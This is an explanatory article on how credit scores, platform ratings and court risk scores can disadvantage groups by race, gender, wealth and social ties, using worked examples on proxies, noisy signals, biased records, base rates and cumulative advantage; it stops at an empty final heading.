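# Why Formal Reputation Systems Discriminate by Wealth, Social Network, Race and Gender

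## What formal reputation systems are and what discrimination by proxy means

A formal reputation system records people's past conduct, uses fixed rules to turn the record into a score or rating, and shows the result to others who have to make decisions about those people. The decision may be about a loan, a flat, a job or a welfare claim, and whoever makes it has usually never met the person being rated.

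Reputation is far older than formal reputation systems. In a village or a trade, people learned whom to trust from gossip, references and their own past dealings, and a cheat could expect word to spread. Informal reputation works among people who know one another, but it does little for newcomers, and it mixes what people did with what their neighbours think of their family, sex or race. A formal system replaces word of mouth with written records and applies the same calculation to everyone.

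Research on discrimination by formal reputation systems deals mainly with three kinds. Credit scores use people's borrowing history to estimate how likely they are to fall behind on a debt. Platform ratings collect the opinions that users of an online marketplace have of one another. On eBay, for example, buyers and sellers originally rated each other +1, 0 or −1 after a sale, and the site showed the running total beside each name. Official risk scores guide courts and other public bodies. A parole board may use one to estimate whether a prisoner will reoffend. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) lists pensions, housing assistance and unemployment benefits among the decisions that automated systems can shape. All three kinds can rank people along lines of race, gender, wealth and social ties even when none of these is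 an input.

### How a credit score comes about

In the United States, lenders, courts and debt collectors send information to three national credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. According to the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007), the bureaus then held files on about 225 million people and received more than 4.5 billion items a month. No law requires lenders to report, so some files are fuller than others. A file with too few accounts or years of history to support good predictions is called a thin file. Credit files do not include race, ethnicity, sex, marital status or religion.

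The modeller then turns each file into inputs, such as the number of late payments, the age of the accounts, or the share of a credit limit the borrower has used. A file can yield hundreds of inputs, of which a typical model keeps eight to fifteen. The modeller often divides a continuous quantity into ranges, such as credit use below 50 percent, between 50 and 90 percent, and above 90 percent.

Next come the weights, and for these the modeller needs a target, meaning the recorded outcome that the score should predict. For most general-purpose credit scores the target is a serious delinquency, such as a payment 90 days late, within the next 18 to 24 months. The modeller takes a large sample of people at two dates that far apart, reads the inputs off the earlier date, and checks who had gone "bad" by the later one. A standard method, logistic regression, then finds the weights that best fit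 this equation:

log (chance of good ÷ chance of bad) = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Each x is an input, for example 1 if a person uses more than 90 percent of the available credit and 0 otherwise, and each w is its weight. A result of 3 means about twenty good payers for every bad one. Because the inputs overlap, each weight depends on which other inputs the model includes. An input can therefore pick up predictive power from something the modeller left out, which causes much of the trouble with proxies.

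The last step converts the result into a familiar number. The FICO score, the most widely used in the United States, runs from 300 to 850, with higher numbers for lower risk. Each lender chooses its own cut-off or sets interest rates by score. In figures the Federal Reserve took from Fair Isaac, the company behind FICO, about 40 percent of new accounts went bad among people scoring below 520, compared with less than 1 percent among people scoring 760 or above. Most accounts in the lower group therefore did not go bad, despite the much higher risk.

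Official risk scores are built in much the same way but predict a different outcome. Platform ratings usually skip the fitting, and the site just adds up or averages users' opinions. In every type of system, the choice of what to count matters a great deal. Zuiderveen Borgesius imagines a company that trains a system to find good employees and defines "good" as rarely late. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average and live further from work, that definition puts them at a disadvantage, however well they do the job.

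### Scoring as a remedy for prejudice

Credit scoring began in the late 1950s in the credit departments of large American stores and in finance companies. Until then, loan officers judged applications by experience. Two officers could look at different facts about the same applicant or weigh the same facts differently, which left room for prejudice. Congress barred lenders from considering sex or marital status in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, and added race, religion and national origin in 1976. A score that a computer calculated from repayment records seemed the natural way to comply.

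In *Consumer Understanding and Awareness of the Credit Granting Process*, St. John (2003) told a US Senate committee on behalf of Fair Isaac, a seller of credit scores, that scoring had transformed lending "so that it is no longer simply based on who you know". The company said that lenders who switched from officers' judgement to scores commonly accepted 20 to 30 percent more applicants without a higher rate of loss. Bankers could also point to a 1999 fair-lending settlement between the Justice Department and Deposit Guaranty Bank. In the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Credit Scoring Overview* (2003), a lawyer for the American Bankers Association attributed the violations to loan officers who overrode the bank's credit score as they pleased.

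People have since made a similar case for platform ratings. In *The role of reputation systems in digital discrimination*, Kas, Corten and van de Rijt (2022) trace this argument to studies in which ethnic minorities suffered a smaller disadvantage once they had ratings, but they consider its conclusion premature.

As early as 1978, Capon argued in *Discrimination in Screening of Credit Applicants* that a point system could be objective and still let creditors discriminate arbitrarily. Calvin Bradford, a fair-lending consultant, dismissed Fair Isaac's position that its scores could not discriminate because race was not among the variables. That position addresses concerns about biased loan officers but overlooks that the remaining variables may reveal an applicant's race.

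### Proxies, and two senses of proxy discrimination

Race and sex are protected characteristics, which means the law forbids basing certain decisions on them. A proxy is another input that carries information about a protected characteristic. The usual example is the postcode. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) gives the example of a city whose neighbourhoods divide along ethnic lines, where an address strongly indicates ethnicity. Several inputs can act as a proxy together even when none does alone. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) measure this effect by training a second model to predict the protected characteristic from all the other inputs. If the model predicts race accurately, deleting the race column from the data removes very little information about race.

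In *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, Tschantz (2022) distinguishes the claim that zip code (the American postcode) is a proxy for race from the claim that a particular model uses it as one. An auditor can establish the first by showing that zip code correlates with race, but establishing the second requires showing that zip code affects the score. Almost any input correlates a little with race, so an auditor who relies on correlation alone could call nearly every input a proxy. Tschantz treats being a proxy as a matter of degree.

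In the broad sense, proxy discrimination is any disadvantage to a group that arises because a score uses inputs correlated with group membership. *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) defends a narrower definition, in which the input must be useful to the decision-maker at least partly because of its link to the protected group. Its example of deliberate proxy discrimination is redlining, the refusal of American financial firms to serve mainly Black districts. Proxy discrimination can also be unintentional. If a protected characteristic helps to predict the outcome being predicted, and no permitted input captures that information more directly, a program that searches for correlations will find substitutes for it on its own.

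Their test case is a life insurer whose pricing model charges more to members of a Facebook group. The group campaigns for African Americans' access to genetic tests for BRCA variants, which raise the risk of cancer. Membership predicts claims because members are more likely than others to have such a variant in the family. If the model includes genetic status, membership no longer predicts claims, so the insurer has discriminated by proxy on genetic information. If the model includes race instead, membership predicts claims as well as before. The insurer therefore probably hasn't discriminated by proxy on race in the narrow sense, even if Black customers pay more, but it has in the broad sense.

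In *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions*, Fagan constructs a lending example of the same test. A bank's model predicts default from a change of surname and the number of joint accounts, each of which accounts for half of the model's predictive power. When a statistician adds marital status to the model, neither fact adds any predictive power.

Whether a postcode is a proxy in the narrow sense depends on why it predicts default. Suppose a lender gives lower scores to a mainly minority district. If the district's main employer is failing, the postcode will predict default equally well among majority and minority residents there, and the minority's lower scores are proxy discrimination only in the broad sense. If the postcode predicts default only because it reveals ethnicity, and minority residents tend to have smaller family savings that the lender cannot see, the narrow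 sense applies too. But if the lender had data on savings, postcode and ethnicity might both stop helping to predict default. The narrow sense is therefore awkward for a regulator to apply, because the answer depends on what else the model contains. The broad sense is too inclusive, since it covers almost every useful input. Tschantz does not choose a single definition and treats the term as covering a cluster of related concerns.

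### Gaps, errors and unlawful discrimination

Arguments about scores often fail to distinguish gaps between groups, errors that affect one group more than others, and illegal discrimination. Each can occur without the others.

A gap is a difference between groups in scores or in the decisions based on them. Auditors often express it as an adverse impact ratio, one group's approval rate divided by that of a reference group. American consumer lenders generally may not ask applicants their race, so auditors tend to estimate it from surname and address, using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) points out that a low ratio may reflect only a real difference in creditworthiness.

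Whether a score's errors disadvantage a group is harder to determine, because there is more than one way to count them. Suppose a hypothetical score sorts 100 people from each of two groups into high and low risk of default.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High risk: people | 20 | 50 |
| High risk: of these, default | 8 | 20 |
| Low risk: people | 80 | 50 |
| Low risk: of these, default | 8 | 5 |
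| Base rate | 16% | 25% |
| False positive rate | 12 of 84 (14%) | 30 of 75 (40%) |

The base rate is the share of a group for whom the target, here default, occurs. The score is calibrated across the groups, which means that people with the same mark default at the same rate in both groups, 40 percent for a high-risk mark and 10 percent for a low-risk mark. A lender who looks only at the marks has no reason to treat A and B differently. But the false positive rate, which is the share of people who would have repaid but were marked as high risk, is nearly three times as high in group B. A reliable payer from group B has good reason to call that unfair, and the lender can truthfully reply that each mark corresponds to the same default rate in both groups.

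More care in the modelling would not remove the conflict. Write b for the base rate, v for the share of high-risk people who default, and t for the share of defaulters whom the score catches. Then

false positive rate = b/(1 − b) × (1 − v)/v × t

If v is the same in both groups and b differs, the false positive rates can match only if t differs, unless the score never marks a good payer as high risk. For group B to have A's rate of 14 percent, the score would have to catch about 29 percent of B's defaulters, against 50 percent of A's. Base rates do differ in practice. In the data that Ceccon and colleagues use on COMPAS, a risk score from the American courts, 39 percent of white and 52 percent of Black defendants reoffended. These figures count only recorded offences, so where the police watch some neighbourhoods more closely, part of a difference in base rates comes from the closer policing.

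Lenders sometimes cite a weaker fact instead of calibration. The Federal Reserve found that within every major demographic group, people with better scores default less. This can be true even if the scores overstate one group's risk by a constant amount. Scores can also have more random error for one group, often because of thin credit files. They then separate good risks from bad ones less well, even if they are right on average.

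A model can rate a group as safer on average and still overestimate its risk. Coots and colleagues audited about 80,000 loans from an American online lending platform whose model rated women, on average, as safer than men. Yet loans to women earned 9.1 percent a year and loans to men 8.3 percent, which they attribute to the model overestimating women's risk. Adding race and gender to the model could correct the error, but fair-lending law forbids it.

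Legal definitions of discrimination are different. In American law, disparate treatment means basing a decision on a protected characteristic or a stand-in for it. Disparate impact means that a neutral rule harms a protected group more than others without sufficient justification, though its standing in lending law is disputed. European law has a similar concept called indirect discrimination. Whether a rule is justified tends to depend on whether there was a less discriminatory alternative, meaning a model that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller gap between groups.

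Bradford used a deliberately extreme example to show how much depends on what counts as "justification". A lender rejects everyone who scores below 620. That excludes all 10,000 minority applicants and 20,000 of the 90,000 white applicants, and in both groups one rejected person in ten would have defaulted. The cut-off excludes every defaulter, but it also excludes all 9,000 minority applicants who would have repaid, and about a fifth of the white applicants who would have. Bradford thought real cut-offs in mainstream mortgage lending also rejected close to nine good payers for every bad one.

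Wealth and social ties mostly fall outside these rules. As Zuiderveen Borgesius notes, most non-discrimination statutes cover only protected characteristics, so a system that sorts people by something else can reinforce social inequality without breaking them. American credit law is partly an exception because it limits how lenders may treat income from public assistance. Otherwise, a lender may generally prefer the rich to the poor, or applicants with solvent friends to applicants without, so long as the preference does not amount to unlawful discrimination by race or sex. Such a preference could easily do so, because wealth differs by race and people tend to form ties with others like themselves (homophily). FICO scores leave out salary, occupation and address, but they include the share of a credit limit that a borrower has used, which tends to rise when somebody loses a job and has no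 savings.

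## Models of how a score that leaves out race or gender can still rank people by it

Deleting race and sex from a lender's data does not stop its scores from differing by race and sex. As Kim notes in *Race-Aware Algorithms*, people who work on algorithmic fairness disagree about how to define it but largely agree on this point, and discarding the information also makes bias harder to detect. Four mechanisms can produce the difference. The remaining inputs may take on the predictive power of the deleted variable. The score may be noisier for one group than for another. The records used to measure the outcome being predicted may capture the same conduct more often in one group. Or the outcome may really occur more often in one group, in which case even a well-made score produces unequal errors. All four can affect the same score, but each involves different math and disappears under different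 conditions.

### How a postcode inherits the weight of a missing group

Suppose that a lender's majority customers default 10 percent of the time and its minority customers 20 percent of the time, wherever they live. Write G = 1 for a minority customer and G = 0 for anyone else. Then, in percentage points,

default = 10 + 10G

The law forbids the lender to use G, so the modeller drops it. The data still show which of two districts each customer lives in. Minority customers make up 80 percent of the eastern district and 20 percent of the western one. With P = 1 for the east and P = 0 for the west, the average value of G is 0.2 + 0.6P. Putting that in place of G gives

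default = 10 + 10 × (0.2 + 0.6P) = 12 + 6P

Living in the east makes nobody default, yet the postcode now carries a weight of 6 points. In general, let g be the weight of the group, d the strength with which the postcode predicts membership of it, and w the weight the postcode would have in a model that included the group. Then

weight of the postcode without the group in the model = w + g × d

In the example, w is 0, g is 10 and d is 0.6. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, called this "simply classic omitted variable bias", which arises when a model leaves out a variable that predicts the outcome and is correlated with one of the inputs.

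The extra weight applies to everyone in the east, whatever their group. A majority customer there has a true risk of 10 percent and a predicted risk of 18 percent. A minority customer in the west has a true risk of 20 percent and a predicted risk of 12 percent. If the districts are equally large, the average prediction is 16.8 percent for the minority and 13.2 percent for the majority, so the score reproduces 3.6 points, or 36 percent, of the true 10-point gap. The postcode also accounts for 36 percent of the variation in group membership. These two shares are equal in any linear model whose inputs are related to risk only through group membership, however many inputs there are. If twenty inputs together account for 90 percent of the variation in membership, the score reproduces 9 of the 10 points.

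Most real inputs also have some predictive value of their own. *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (2020), a law review article on risk scores in the criminal courts, includes an invented data set of 50 Black and 50 white defendants, some of whom fail to appear in court. Of these, 80% of the Black defendants and 30% of the white defendants have a criminal record. When the model includes race, a record adds 54.1 percentage points to the predicted chance of a missed court date, and being Black adds 33.0. Defendants with a record are about 50.5 percentage points more likely to be Black than those without one. Dropping race from the model therefore raises the weight on a record to 54.1 + 33.0 × 0.505, or about 70.8 points.

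| Model | Average predicted risk, white defendants | Average predicted risk, Black defendants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and record both count | 20% | 80% | 60 points |
| Race left out, record weighs 70.8 | 32% | 68% | 35 points |
| Record weighs 54.1, everyone gets the same value for race | 37% | 64% | 27 points |

Leaving race out narrows the gap a good deal compared with using it openly. Of the about 35 points that remain, about 27 arise because a record predicts missed court dates even among defendants of the same race. The other 8 or so arise because a record serves as a proxy for race.

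The product g × d is zero if either part is zero. The strength d is zero only if no input or combination of inputs is related to the group, which hardly ever happens. So the practical question is usually whether the group still predicts the outcome once the model contains everything else, which is what g measures. Prince and Schwarcz classify cases by why the group is predictive. The gene for Huntington's disease causes the disease, so no other data would replace it. A life insurer barred from using the gene would find that visits to a patients' support website predict claims, even after it collected more data. Sex predicts car accidents largely because young women drive more carefully than young men. Care is hard to measure, so sex, or a proxy for it, stays predictive until insurers install devices that record sudden braking. If an employer needs tall workers and has no data on height, a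 program may use applicants' film-viewing habits as a stand-in for sex, and sex as a stand-in for height. Once the data include height, both stand-ins become useless.

More data therefore raises d, because many inputs together reveal a person's group better than a few do, but lowers g, because some of the new inputs directly measure what the group was a proxy for. In lending, data such as family savings might bring g for race close to zero.

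Some developers of scores have checked whether g is zero. The commission that designed Virginia's risk score for sentencing found that race strongly predicted reoffending. It left race out because it judged that race was "standing in" for deprivation, poor schools and scarce jobs, and it acknowledged that the score lost some predictive power. Researchers who built a score for violence among psychiatric patients also dropped race, and found that accuracy barely changed. This is limited evidence against a proxy effect. Dropping race barely reduces accuracy if race predicts nothing beyond the other inputs, but the same is true if the other inputs reveal race almost perfectly, which is when the proxy effect is largest.

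In car and home insurance, the dispute depends on g. American insurers charge more to people with poor credit records, because such people file more claims. Critics suspect that the records are standing in for low income, since a poor household may claim for a modest loss that a richer one would cover itself. Prince and Schwarcz find that explanation plausible but say much of the evidence suggests instead that credit records measure how careful people are. An earlier study, which Schwarcz co-wrote, found no sign that one insurer's credit-based scores were standing in for income. Minority customers could still pay more on average, because carefulness as credit records measure it may differ between racial groups.

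### How noise lowers the scores of good risks

A score can put a group at a disadvantage even if the group is exactly as creditworthy as everyone else and no input stands in for it, provided that the data say less about its members. The economist Edmund Phelps set out the basic model in 1972, and Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, restated and criticised it. An employer wants to know a worker's true ability but sees only a signal, such as a test result, which equals the ability plus random error. Let r be the reliability of the signal:

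r = variance of true ability ÷ (variance of true ability + variance of the error)

If the signal is perfect, r is 1. If it is pure noise, r is 0. When ability and error both follow the normal bell curve, the best available estimate is

estimate = (1 − r) × group mean + r × signal

The less reliable a test score is, the more it makes sense for an employer to discount it and rely on the average for the applicant's group. Suppose two groups are equally able on average, with a mean of 50, and the employer hires anyone whose estimated ability is at least 60. One applicant from each group scores 70. In the group where the score's reliability, r, is 0.8, the estimate is 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 70 = 66, and the employer hires the applicant. In the group where r is 0.4, the estimate is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 70 = 58, and the employer rejects the applicant.

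A less reliable signal raises the estimate for people whose signal is below the mean. A signal of 30 gives an estimate of 34 if r is 0.8, but 42 if r is 0.4. An employer with a cut-off of 40 would hire only the applicant with the less reliable signal. The same formula gives the effect on whole groups. The table assumes true ability has a standard deviation of 10 in both groups.

| | r = 0.8 | r = 0.4 |
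|---|---|---|
| Signal needed to pass a cut-off of 60 | 62.5 | 75 |
| Share of the group that passes | 13% | 6% |
| Signal needed to pass a cut-off of 40 | 37.5 | 25 |
| Share of the group that passes | 87% | 94% |

So noise in a group's scores hurts the group when few people qualify, as with the cheapest loans or a sought-after job, and helps it slightly when nearly everyone does. When few qualify, the adverse impact ratio is below one half, even though the groups do not differ in ability.

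The effect on the group's approval rate disappears if the signal is equally reliable for both groups, or if the cut-off is exactly at the common mean. The effect on average pay disappears if there is no cut-off, which was Aigner and Cain's main criticism of Phelps. If an employer hires everyone and pays each worker the estimate, then among workers with noisy signals the able lose and the weak gain, and the group's average pay is the same. To get a lower average, they had to add either a cut-off or an employer who dislikes uncertainty and pays slightly less to anyone whose ability is hard to judge.

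They doubted that dislike of risk could explain pay gaps of 10 to 30 percent between Black and white workers with the same schooling. Large firms can tolerate occasional hiring mistakes, and employers who mind risk less should bid up the wages of underpaid workers. A large pay penalty would also give someone a reason to design a better test. They did think that test reliability differed by race, citing evidence that the Scholastic Aptitude Test, the American college entrance exam, predicted college grades less well for Black students than for white students. Their doubts apply less to lending, where lenders normally use a cut-off.

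In credit scoring, the decision-maker can use the formula without knowing each applicant's group, because the file itself shows how reliable it is. Someone whose only account was opened last year has a thin file, and a model trained on past borrowers gives that account little weight and relies mostly on the average for people with similar files. If members of a minority have thin files more often, as researchers have found in American credit data, the model discounts their good records more often without any information about race. Where nothing in the data reveals whose signals are noisier, the model applies one value of r to everybody. High scores then overstate the quality of people in the noisier group, so the errors favour them at a strict cut-off.

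### How uneven records build a gap into the target

A modeller trains a score on recorded outcomes, and the share of people with a recorded outcome depends on two things:

recorded rate = true rate × share of cases detected

Suppose that 20 percent of the people in each of two groups break some rule, and that inspectors detect half the cases in one group and a quarter in the other. The recorded rates are then 10 percent and 5 percent. Any model that predicts the records well will rate the more closely watched group as twice as risky, although both groups break the rule equally often.

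When a score leaves out the group, the model can learn a false difference between groups only through inputs related to the group, such as postcode. The uneven records create a group weight g of 5 points where the true weight is zero, and a postcode with d of 0.6 picks up 3 of those points (0.6 × 5). If no input were related to the group, the model would spread the false difference evenly over everyone, and both groups would have the same average score.

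This interaction helps to explain an experiment by Ceccon and colleagues. They took seven data sets, which covered subjects such as income, credit risk, reoffending and skin disease, and damaged the training data in controlled ways. Sometimes they removed some or all of the disadvantaged group. Sometimes they took a share f of that group's good outcomes and marked them as bad, which turns a true bad rate of b into

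recorded bad rate = b + f × (1 − b)

With b = 20 percent and f = 0.25, the recorded rate is 40 percent. The researchers also strengthened or weakened the proxies, then tested every model on unaltered data. Removing people from the training data did less harm than the fairness literature tends to assume, while wrong outcomes combined with strong proxies did far more. The researchers introduced these flaws themselves, and flaws in real records may be less regular. Still, the result suggests that collecting more data about a neglected group will do little good if the new outcomes are as skewed as the old ones.

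The records may also consist of other people's decisions. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a British medical school that had more applicants than it could handle in the 1980s and wrote a program to sort them. The program learned from the school's earlier admissions decisions, which had been biased against women and people with an immigrant background, and it reproduced that bias. Police records depend on where officers patrol, which matters for court scores such as COMPAS, and medical records miss illness among people who struggle to see a doctor. Lenders have less discretion over whether to record a payment as 90 days late, since a computer logs it. Some discretion may remain earlier on, for instance if a bank's staff phone some customers with a reminder before the 90 days run out but not others.

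The mechanism disappears if inspectors detect misconduct equally well in both groups. If they caught half the cases in each, the records would show 10 percent for both, and the score would understate misconduct without favouring either group. A modeller who has only the records cannot tell whether detection was equal. Even if it was not, the score will pass a calibration check, because 10 percent of people with a predicted risk of 10 percent will have a recorded violation. To find the fault, the modeller needs an independent measure of conduct, such as random inspections.

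### How unequal base rates produce unequal errors

The last mechanism follows from arithmetic and needs no missing variable, noise or faulty record. Suppose two groups have 1,200 people each, and half the people in one group and 40 percent of those in the other will default. The score marks 65 percent of the defaulters in each group as high risk, and 60 percent of the people it marks do default.

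| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Will default | 600 | 480 |
| Defaulters marked high risk (65%) | 390 | 312 |
| Everyone marked high risk (defaulters are 60% of these) | 650 | 520 |
| Good payers marked high risk | 260 | 208 |
| All good payers | 600 | 720 |
| False positive rate | 43% | 29% |

The false positive formula given earlier comes from doing the same steps with letters: b for the base rate, v for the share of high-risk people who default and t for the share of defaulters caught. Out of N people, bN default and the score catches tbN of them. These make up a share v of everyone marked high risk, so the good payers marked high risk number tbN × (1 − v)/v. There are (1 − b)N good payers in all. Dividing one by the other gives

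false positive rate = b/(1 − b) × (1 − v)/v × t

Chouldechova's *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) used this identity to show that if a high-risk mark means the same chance of default in two groups with different base rates, the score can't have both the same false positive rate and the same miss rate in each group. For the false positive rates to be equal, the score would have to catch very different shares of the two groups' defaulters, or v would have to differ, so that a high-risk mark meant a 60 percent chance of default in one group and 50 percent in the other.

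Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that give each person a probability instead of a simple mark. The proof is short. If a score is calibrated within a group, its average equals the base rate b. Let x be the average score of the people who turn out good and y the average score of those who turn out bad. Then b = (1 − b)x + by, which rearranges to

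x = (1 − y) × b/(1 − b)

If x and y must be the same in both groups but b differs, the equation can hold in both only if y is 1 and x is 0. The score would then give every future defaulter a probability of 1 and everyone else a probability of 0, which no real score does. The conflict therefore disappears only when the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. Kleinberg and his co-authors also showed that a score can come close to meeting all the conditions at once only when the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

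### Whether accurate prediction can discriminate

Unequal errors thus don't prove that a modeller was careless or that a score is biased. Some researchers go further and argue that if a score predicts accurately and the decision-maker applies one cut-off to everyone, the gap between groups isn't discrimination. Aigner and Cain made an early version of this argument about wages. They defined economic discrimination as unequal pay for equal productivity. If one group is less productive on average and the test is imperfect, they argued, an employer who pays both groups equally for equal test results underpays the more productive group.

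*Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies et al., 2017) applied similar reasoning to courts. A judge who wants to prevent the most crime while detaining a given number of people should use one cut-off on the risk of reoffending. Equal false positive rates generally require a different cut-off for each race, so the judge would release one defendant and detain another with the same risk. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) added that a group's error rates depend on how its members' risks are spread around the cut-off, so error rates are a poor guide to whether the cut-off is fair.

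The argument is right about error rates, but its proponents accept important limits to it. A score that predicts arrests accurately may still predict crime badly, and Corbett-Davies and Goel regard such errors in measuring the outcome as a serious problem. A lender can also choose to ignore useful information. Imagine a district where half the residents have a 5 percent risk of default and half have a 25 percent risk, and their repayment records show which is which. If a lender ignores the records and gives everyone a score of 15 percent, the score is calibrated because it is accurate on average. The lender can then use it to refuse the whole district, which is redlining.

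In Aigner and Cain's model, when the estimate includes the group mean, a worker from the group with the lower mean gets a lower estimate, on average, than an equally able worker from the other group. The difference is (1 − r) times the difference between the means. If the means are 50 and 40 and both workers have a true ability of 70, their average estimates are 66 and 64 when r is 0.8, and 58 and 52 when r is 0.4. Each group as a whole still receives what its productivity justifies. Aigner and Cain attributed the difference to whatever lowered the group's average, such as poor schooling, and did not count it as discrimination by the employer. They did use the term for one case of correct prediction, in which cautious employers pay a group less only because the available tests measure it badly. A lender or employer can often raise r, and so reduce the difference, by paying for better information,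 which weakens the defence that the prediction was as accurate as it could be.

Hellman's *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) replies to the argument from calibration. She argued that calibration concerns what to believe about a person, while fairness usually concerns how to treat them. She proposed looking at the ratio of false positives to misses, which shows how a decision-maker trades off the two kinds of mistake. A difference in that ratio between groups is a reason for suspicion, though not proof of unfairness. Her measure doesn't always support the critics. In the example with base rates of 50 and 40 percent, the score wrongly flags 260 good payers and misses 210 defaulters in the first group, and wrongly flags 208 and misses 168 in the second. Both ratios are 1.24, so her measure gives no reason for suspicion, even though the false positive rates are 43 and 29 percent.

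Prince and Schwarcz object on different grounds, arguing that some American laws forbid using certain information precisely because it predicts well. Health insurers may not charge people more for being ill, although ill people cost more, and employers may not consider age or disability even where these predict the hours someone will work. These laws aim to prevent outcomes such as a woman struggling to buy life insurance after she reports domestic abuse. A score that brings about the same outcome through proxies defeats the law's purpose, even if the score is accurate. Aigner and Cain would not necessarily disagree, since they noted that the legal meaning of discrimination need not follow the economic one. The objection is strongest where the law deliberately protects a predictive trait. It applies less to a gap that comes from, say, unequal incomes.

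For gaps of that kind, some scholars ask where the inequality came from. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has warned that a poor credit rating or an arrest record may result from past discrimination, so that an accurate score extends the effects of that discrimination. On this view, a score should exclude inputs that are linked to race because of discrimination and keep the rest. Existing tools don't apply this rule consistently. *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* compares eight widely used risk tools for police, courts and parole boards. All eight leave out race and six leave out education or employment, but none leaves out criminal history, although there is ample evidence that discriminatory policing lengthens Black defendants' records.

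Sorting inputs by their history requires a judgement on each one, but excluding every correlated input is not a workable alternative. Ellen Kurtz, then head of research at Philadelphia's probation and parole department, said in 2012, "If you wanted to remove everything correlated with race, you couldn't use anything." Her argument applies to banning correlated inputs, not to correcting their weights. A modeller who has data on race can estimate g × d and subtract it from the weight of a criminal record or a postcode, leaving w.

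## Models of how scores build on earlier scores and on people's social ties

Each mechanism described so far can create a gap in a single round of scoring. But a score also affects who gets a loan or booking, and so who has the chance to improve their record before the next round. The sociologist Robert K. Merton described this kind of process in science, where well-known researchers get more credit for similar work and so become even better known. Sociologists call it cumulative advantage and have since applied the idea to schooling and careers.

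### The newcomer's first review

On a hypothetical home-rental platform, hosts accept 50 percent of requests from travellers in group A who have no reviews, and 30 percent from those in group B who have none. Every stay earns the guest a good review, and hosts accept 70 percent of requests from guests with a good review, whatever their group. Members of both groups make equally good guests, and nobody gives up after a refusal.

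After one request, half of A's newcomers still have no review, and so do 70 percent of B's. After two requests the shares are 25 and 49 percent, and so on. The acceptance rates at request number n, in percent, are therefore

A: 70 − 20 × 0.5ⁿ⁻¹

B: 70 − 40 × 0.7ⁿ⁻¹

| Request | A: no review yet | B: no review yet | A: accepted | B: accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0 points |
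| 2 | 50% | 70% | 60.0% | 42.0% | 18.0 points |
| 3 | 25% | 49% | 65.0% | 50.4% | 14.6 points |
| 4 | 12.5% | 34.3% | 67.5% | 56.3% | 11.2 points |
| 10 | 0.2% | 4.0% | 70.0% | 68.4% | 1.6 points |

By the fourth request the gap is still 11 points, down from 20, even though hosts treat guests with reviews alike. An analyst who looked only at guests with reviews would find no discrimination. The gap eventually fades, but the average member of B ends up 0.93 stays behind.

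Several of the example's assumptions favor the platform. If only half of all stays led to a review, the gap at the fourth request would be 16 points. If half of the newcomers gave up after each refusal, two thirds of A's members would eventually get a first review but only 46 percent of B's, and the gap would never close. If a review were more valuable, so that hosts accepted 90 percent of requests from reviewed guests, the gap would grow to 22 points at the second request before it began to shrink.

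Racial discrimination in hiring can also build up over successive rounds. Bohren, Hull and Imas (2025), in *Systemic Discrimination*, find that this happens because employers discriminate more by race among applicants without experience, and then give experience a lot of weight. They measured both effects with an "iterated audit", an experiment that follows discrimination from one hiring decision into the next.

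### How much of a gap comes from earlier decisions

At the fourth request, some hosts are still turning down B's newcomers because of their group, and some guests from B are missing a review because earlier hosts did so. Bohren and colleagues separate these two effects. Direct discrimination means that a decision-maker treats two people differently although everything visible about them except their group is the same. Total discrimination is the average difference in treatment between members of two groups who were equally qualified at some starting point, which the researcher chooses. Systemic discrimination is what remains of that difference if the decision-maker applies the same rule to both groups. It arises because discrimination elsewhere has left the groups with different records. Then

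total discrimination = average direct discrimination + systemic discrimination

In the example, the starting point is guests' arrival on the platform. Direct discrimination is 20 points for guests without reviews and zero for the rest. The share of guests without a review is 21.8 points higher in group B. The analyst can do the calculation in two ways, depending on whose records they use to average direct discrimination.

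| Method | Direct | Systemic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's records for the direct part, hosts' rule for B for the systemic part | 12.5% × 20 = 2.50 | 21.8% × 40 = 8.72 | 11.22 |
| B's records for the direct part, hosts' rule for A for the systemic part | 34.3% × 20 = 6.86 | 21.8% × 20 = 4.36 | 11.22 |

So the direct part is either 22 or 61 percent of the same gap. The two figures differ because a first review raises a B member's chances by 40 points and an A member's by 20. Bohren and colleagues also give a version that averages the two, and here the average is 4.68 points for the direct part and 6.54 for the systemic part.

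The measured amount of discrimination depends even more on the starting point. In lending, Bohren and colleagues note, a researcher could compare applicants with the same credit score and income, applicants who are truly equally creditworthy, or applicants who were equally qualified at some earlier date. Comparing applicants with the same score and income removes any inherited discrimination from the measurement. At the opposite extreme, a researcher who assumes that the groups were identical before any decision counts the whole raw gap as discrimination. Aigner and Cain started from the worker's productivity when the employer makes the decision, which leaves out the effects of earlier schooling. A formula that leaves out race and gives identical files identical scores cannot discriminate directly, so any total discrimination it produces is systemic.

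Group differences inherited from earlier discrimination need different remedies depending on their cause. Earlier discrimination may have made one group's records look worse than its members really are, as when police stop and charge Black people more often. A decision-maker who knows this can correct for it only by treating the groups differently, which fair-lending law forbids. Past refusals may also have left equally reliable borrowers with less information in their credit files. Changing the cut-off doesn't fix that, so the lender needs better information. Finally, earlier discrimination in schools or jobs may have made people less able to repay. In that case the score is accurate, and the remedy lies outside the scoring system.

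### What lenders never learn about the people they refuse

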